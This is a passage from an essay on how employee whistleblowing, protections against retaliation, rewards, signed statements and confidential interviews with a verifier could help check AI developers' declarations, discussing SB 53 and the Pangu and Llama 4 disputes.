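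The official penalties for retaliation are small by comparison. LawAI notes that California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. The employee can also sue for damages, which might cost the company far more, but she would have to endure the lawsuit.

Retaliation is also difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell from this who is right, and some of those colleagues may decide not to risk speaking up.

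One remedy, recommended by Ganz and Koch and modelled on another California law, is to presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. But if visits to a verifier are secret, an engineer could benefit from the presumption only by revealing that she had reported something. The law could instead apply the presumption to everyone who had visited. If whole teams visited every three months, though, the company would have to justify every dismissal on those teams.

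Confidentiality agreements can deter employees from speaking up even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because few employees know which clauses are valid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, therefore treats the attempt to impose such an agreement as itself a violation. Sayidali and colleagues mention a case that ended in an $18 million penalty. They want the same rule for AI companies, because the current bills would help employees only after they had spoken up and needed a defence.

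Many AI engineers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. If an engineer loses her job, she may have to leave the country before a court hears her case. Ganz and Koch suggest letting her stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe her allegation. That would help her pursue her case, though she might still need to find another company willing to hire her.

### How often employees uncover fraud

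Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections extremely effective, citing figures from an older law article that whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries and internal audits 16.5 per cent. The figures closely match those in a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which asked its members about 2,410 cases they had investigated. Tips exposed 39.1 per cent of those cases, but only about half of the tips came from employees. Most of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employees therefore seem to have exposed closer to 20 per cent of the cases than 40.

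A study of bigger frauds produced a similar figure. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using press reports and other records to identify who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

The studies are good evidence that insiders catch things professional inspectors miss, but they don't show how likely any one employee is to speak up. Hundreds of people at a company may have known about a fraud that only one of them reported. The studies also can't show what share of all frauds employees expose, because they include only frauds that somebody discovered.

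Dyck and colleagues also found that, among employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Those who stayed anonymous may have fared better, but an engineer still has good reason to prefer a procedure that never gives her employer her name.

### What AI company staff have said

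In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal.

The letter is good evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak, but its signatories volunteered because they had strong views, and thousands of their colleagues didn't sign. To estimate how staff in general would behave, a researcher would have to ask a random sample whether they know where to report a false statement, whether they trust the people who would receive the report, and whether they have ever noticed a problem and kept quiet. The researcher would have to keep the answers from the employers, because employees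 who distrust their company's reporting channel probably wouldn't trust a company questionnaire about it.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised information on the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. A low number of employee reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to report, so the figures will be hard to interpret without a survey. The number may also be low because the law covers few companies. LawAI could identify only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, publicly known to have passed the law's computing threshold by late January 2026.

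SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except for reports that accuse those officers or directors personally. The channel may be the quickest way to correct an honest mistake in a declaration. But if the declaration is deliberately false, the company learns from an internal report that someone has noticed.

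Companies must inform the relevant employees of their rights, but the law doesn't require them to publish their internal policies. In July 2025, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, assessed seven AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is campaigning for others to do the same. A lawyer or a prospective employee could check whether a published policy allows staff to go to a regulator, but would learn less about whether managers follow it.

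### Two disputes about declared models

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model in mid-2025. In July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub that argued the weights were suspiciously similar to those of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built its model by further training another company's model. Then someone who claimed to work on Pangu posted an account on GitHub that alleged colleagues had copied competitors' models and passed them off as their own.

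The dispute resembles a challenge to a declaration because it concerns how a developer says it made a model. But the public couldn't confirm that the post's author worked at Huawei, and Huawei had an interest in denying the accusation. HonestAGI's analysis didn't settle the matter either, because it depended on how unusual such a similarity would be between two unrelated models. The post therefore mainly shows that someone was willing to make a detailed accusation anonymously, and it doesn't establish that the accusation was true.

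A verifier could have privately confirmed that the account's author worked on the model, then asked several teammates which weights they had started from. It could also have requested copies of the model saved early in training and compared them with Qwen inside a secure enclave. Outsiders could study Pangu only because Huawei had published the weights; otherwise, the insider's account might have been the only evidence.

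The other dispute was about test results. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking for one of them on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. Around the same time, an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by an employee who had resigned, alleged that managers had wanted to mix test questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets.

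In January 2026, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been fudged a little, and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun had recently stopped being Meta's chief AI scientist, but he hadn't led the Llama team. His remarks describe the problem in the engineer's example, where the score is true but comes from a different copy of the model. They don't confirm the anonymous post, because using different versions for different tests isn't the same as training on the questions.

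LeCun was famous, had left the company and was starting his own. An ordinary engineer still working there would have had much more to lose. LeCun's interview also came nine months after the release, which is a long time if the test concerns biological weapons. A private visit in the month of the release might have produced the same information from someone closer to the work.

### Letting staff read risk reports

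Companies could also let their own staff challenge a report before it goes to anyone else. Anthropic promised something like this in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It said it would give staff summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards, leaving out highly sensitive information. A smaller group would get minimally redacted versions of the reports themselves, so they could raise technical safety concerns. Staff could also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

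This is close to the employee check, but without the verifier. It should catch honest errors, because people who know the work see the claims before anyone relies on them. An employee who disagreed would also have a specific statement to dispute, and might later take it to a regulator. However, the policy let the company choose the smaller group and decide what to redact, so the company could leave out anyone likely to object.

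A verifier could build on such reviews by asking for a list of everyone who had read the report, a hash of the version they had read, and a record of their objections. It could then choose some of the readers to interview, including people whose objections the company had rejected. This would be most useful at a company that already runs an honest review, since it would add little work and the secrets would stay with people who had already seen them.

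### Signed statements

The employee statements that Scher considers too weak against a highly competent adversary resemble the certifications required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. Under the act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must personally certify its financial reports each quarter, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one.

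An engineer who notices a false statement in a declaration can normally say nothing, but if she has to sign the declaration, she must either object or endorse something she knows is false. Having to sign also gives her a reason to read it carefully. If the falsehood comes out later, nobody who signed can claim that the declaration wasn't their concern.

The same pressure could backfire. An engineer who signed a false statement in January because her manager was waiting for it has a strong reason to defend it in April. Criminal penalties would make this worse, because telling the verifier the truth would mean confessing to a crime. Letting people withdraw a signature without punishment within a certain time would help, as would having them sign or refuse in private with the verifier.

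A competent adversary would choose signatories who knew nothing or who were loyal. Five people from different divisions might each truthfully state that they knew of no prohibited work, because the work took place in a sixth division. The statements would be stronger evidence if the verifier chose the signatories and each signatory certified only specific lines about their own work. For a company that generally obeys the law, even the simple version may be worthwhile, since it takes little effort and some employees will refuse to sign something they know is false.

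### Rewards

When a person's information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. Scher reports that the SEC has paid more than $2 billion since the programme began in 2010. In the 2024 fiscal year, it awarded about $255 million to 47 people, an average of $5.4 million each.

The best evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The law often applies to health care because the government pays for so much of it in America. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in their sample but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other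 ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards make employees more likely to come forward.

Adding the SEC's reward percentages to SB 53 would achieve little. Ten to 30 per cent of the maximum fine for one violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is less than the median engineer at Anthropic reportedly earns in a year. For a reward to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose, the fine would have to be $6.7 million to $20 million. The federal AI bill offers no rewards. Under a treaty there might be no fine to share, so the verifier would need a fund that paid fixed amounts.

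Rewards that grow with the violation can also give people a reason to wait. An engineer might say nothing about a small breach and report it a year later, when it is much bigger. The SEC can reduce an award when someone unreasonably delays reporting. For AI declarations, it may be simpler to pay the same amount for any confirmed falsehood above a certain size, with a bonus for reporting it early.

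### False accusations

The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made 47 awards that year, mostly for earlier tips because cases take years, but clearly only a small fraction of tips ever lead to a payment. Many of the others are probably honest reports of things that weren't illegal or that the SEC couldn't prove.

Whistleblower laws allow for honest mistakes by requiring that employees reasonably believe what they report. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. They would also protect whistleblowers whatever their motive, since employers often attack motives to discredit valid reports. An engineer who is angry about a missed promotion may still be right about the training data. Someone who knowingly invents a violation wouldn't meet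 the reasonable-belief standard.

False accusations are a particular problem when the developer doesn't know who made them. A rival company could persuade an employee to claim falsely that the developer left a run out of its declarations, and the developer would then spend weeks answering inquiries. But a verifier that interviewed the employee knows who she is. It can check whether she worked on the project and whether her earlier reports turned out to be true, and it could deny rewards to people it caught lying. It can't do any of this with a tip from an unknown address, so a confidential interview should produce better evidence than a fully anonymous hotline.

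The agency also needs people who can understand the accusation. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have ready access to technical experts. An official without that expertise might not know whether an engineer's complaint about a saved copy of a model is trivial or alarming, and might ignore it or open a needless, expensive investigation.

### Asylum

A whistleblower in a hostile state may need to leave the country, since money is of little use to her in prison. Scher suggests offering asylum to her and her family, because a government that can't reach her might punish her relatives instead. Nobody seems to have tested such an offer on AI staff.

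If the verifier offers asylum only after confirming an employee's allegation, it leaves her within her government's reach during the inquiry, when she is in the most danger. But offering asylum to anyone who makes an accusation gives people who simply want to emigrate a reason to invent one. A temporary right to stay abroad could begin as soon as her account seemed credible, and become permanent if the verifier confirmed her account or if going home had become dangerous. Ganz and Koch propose something similar for engineers on American work visas.

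If an engineer and her family disappear a week after her visit, the developer will also know whom to suspect and can start destroying records. The verifier would want to secure the evidence before she leaves, or delay acting on her report until she is safe. She would also have to get her children out of the country without attracting attention, and a government that expects defections may already have made that impossible. Many people in her position would probably prefer to answer a routine question truthfully and go home rather than flee.
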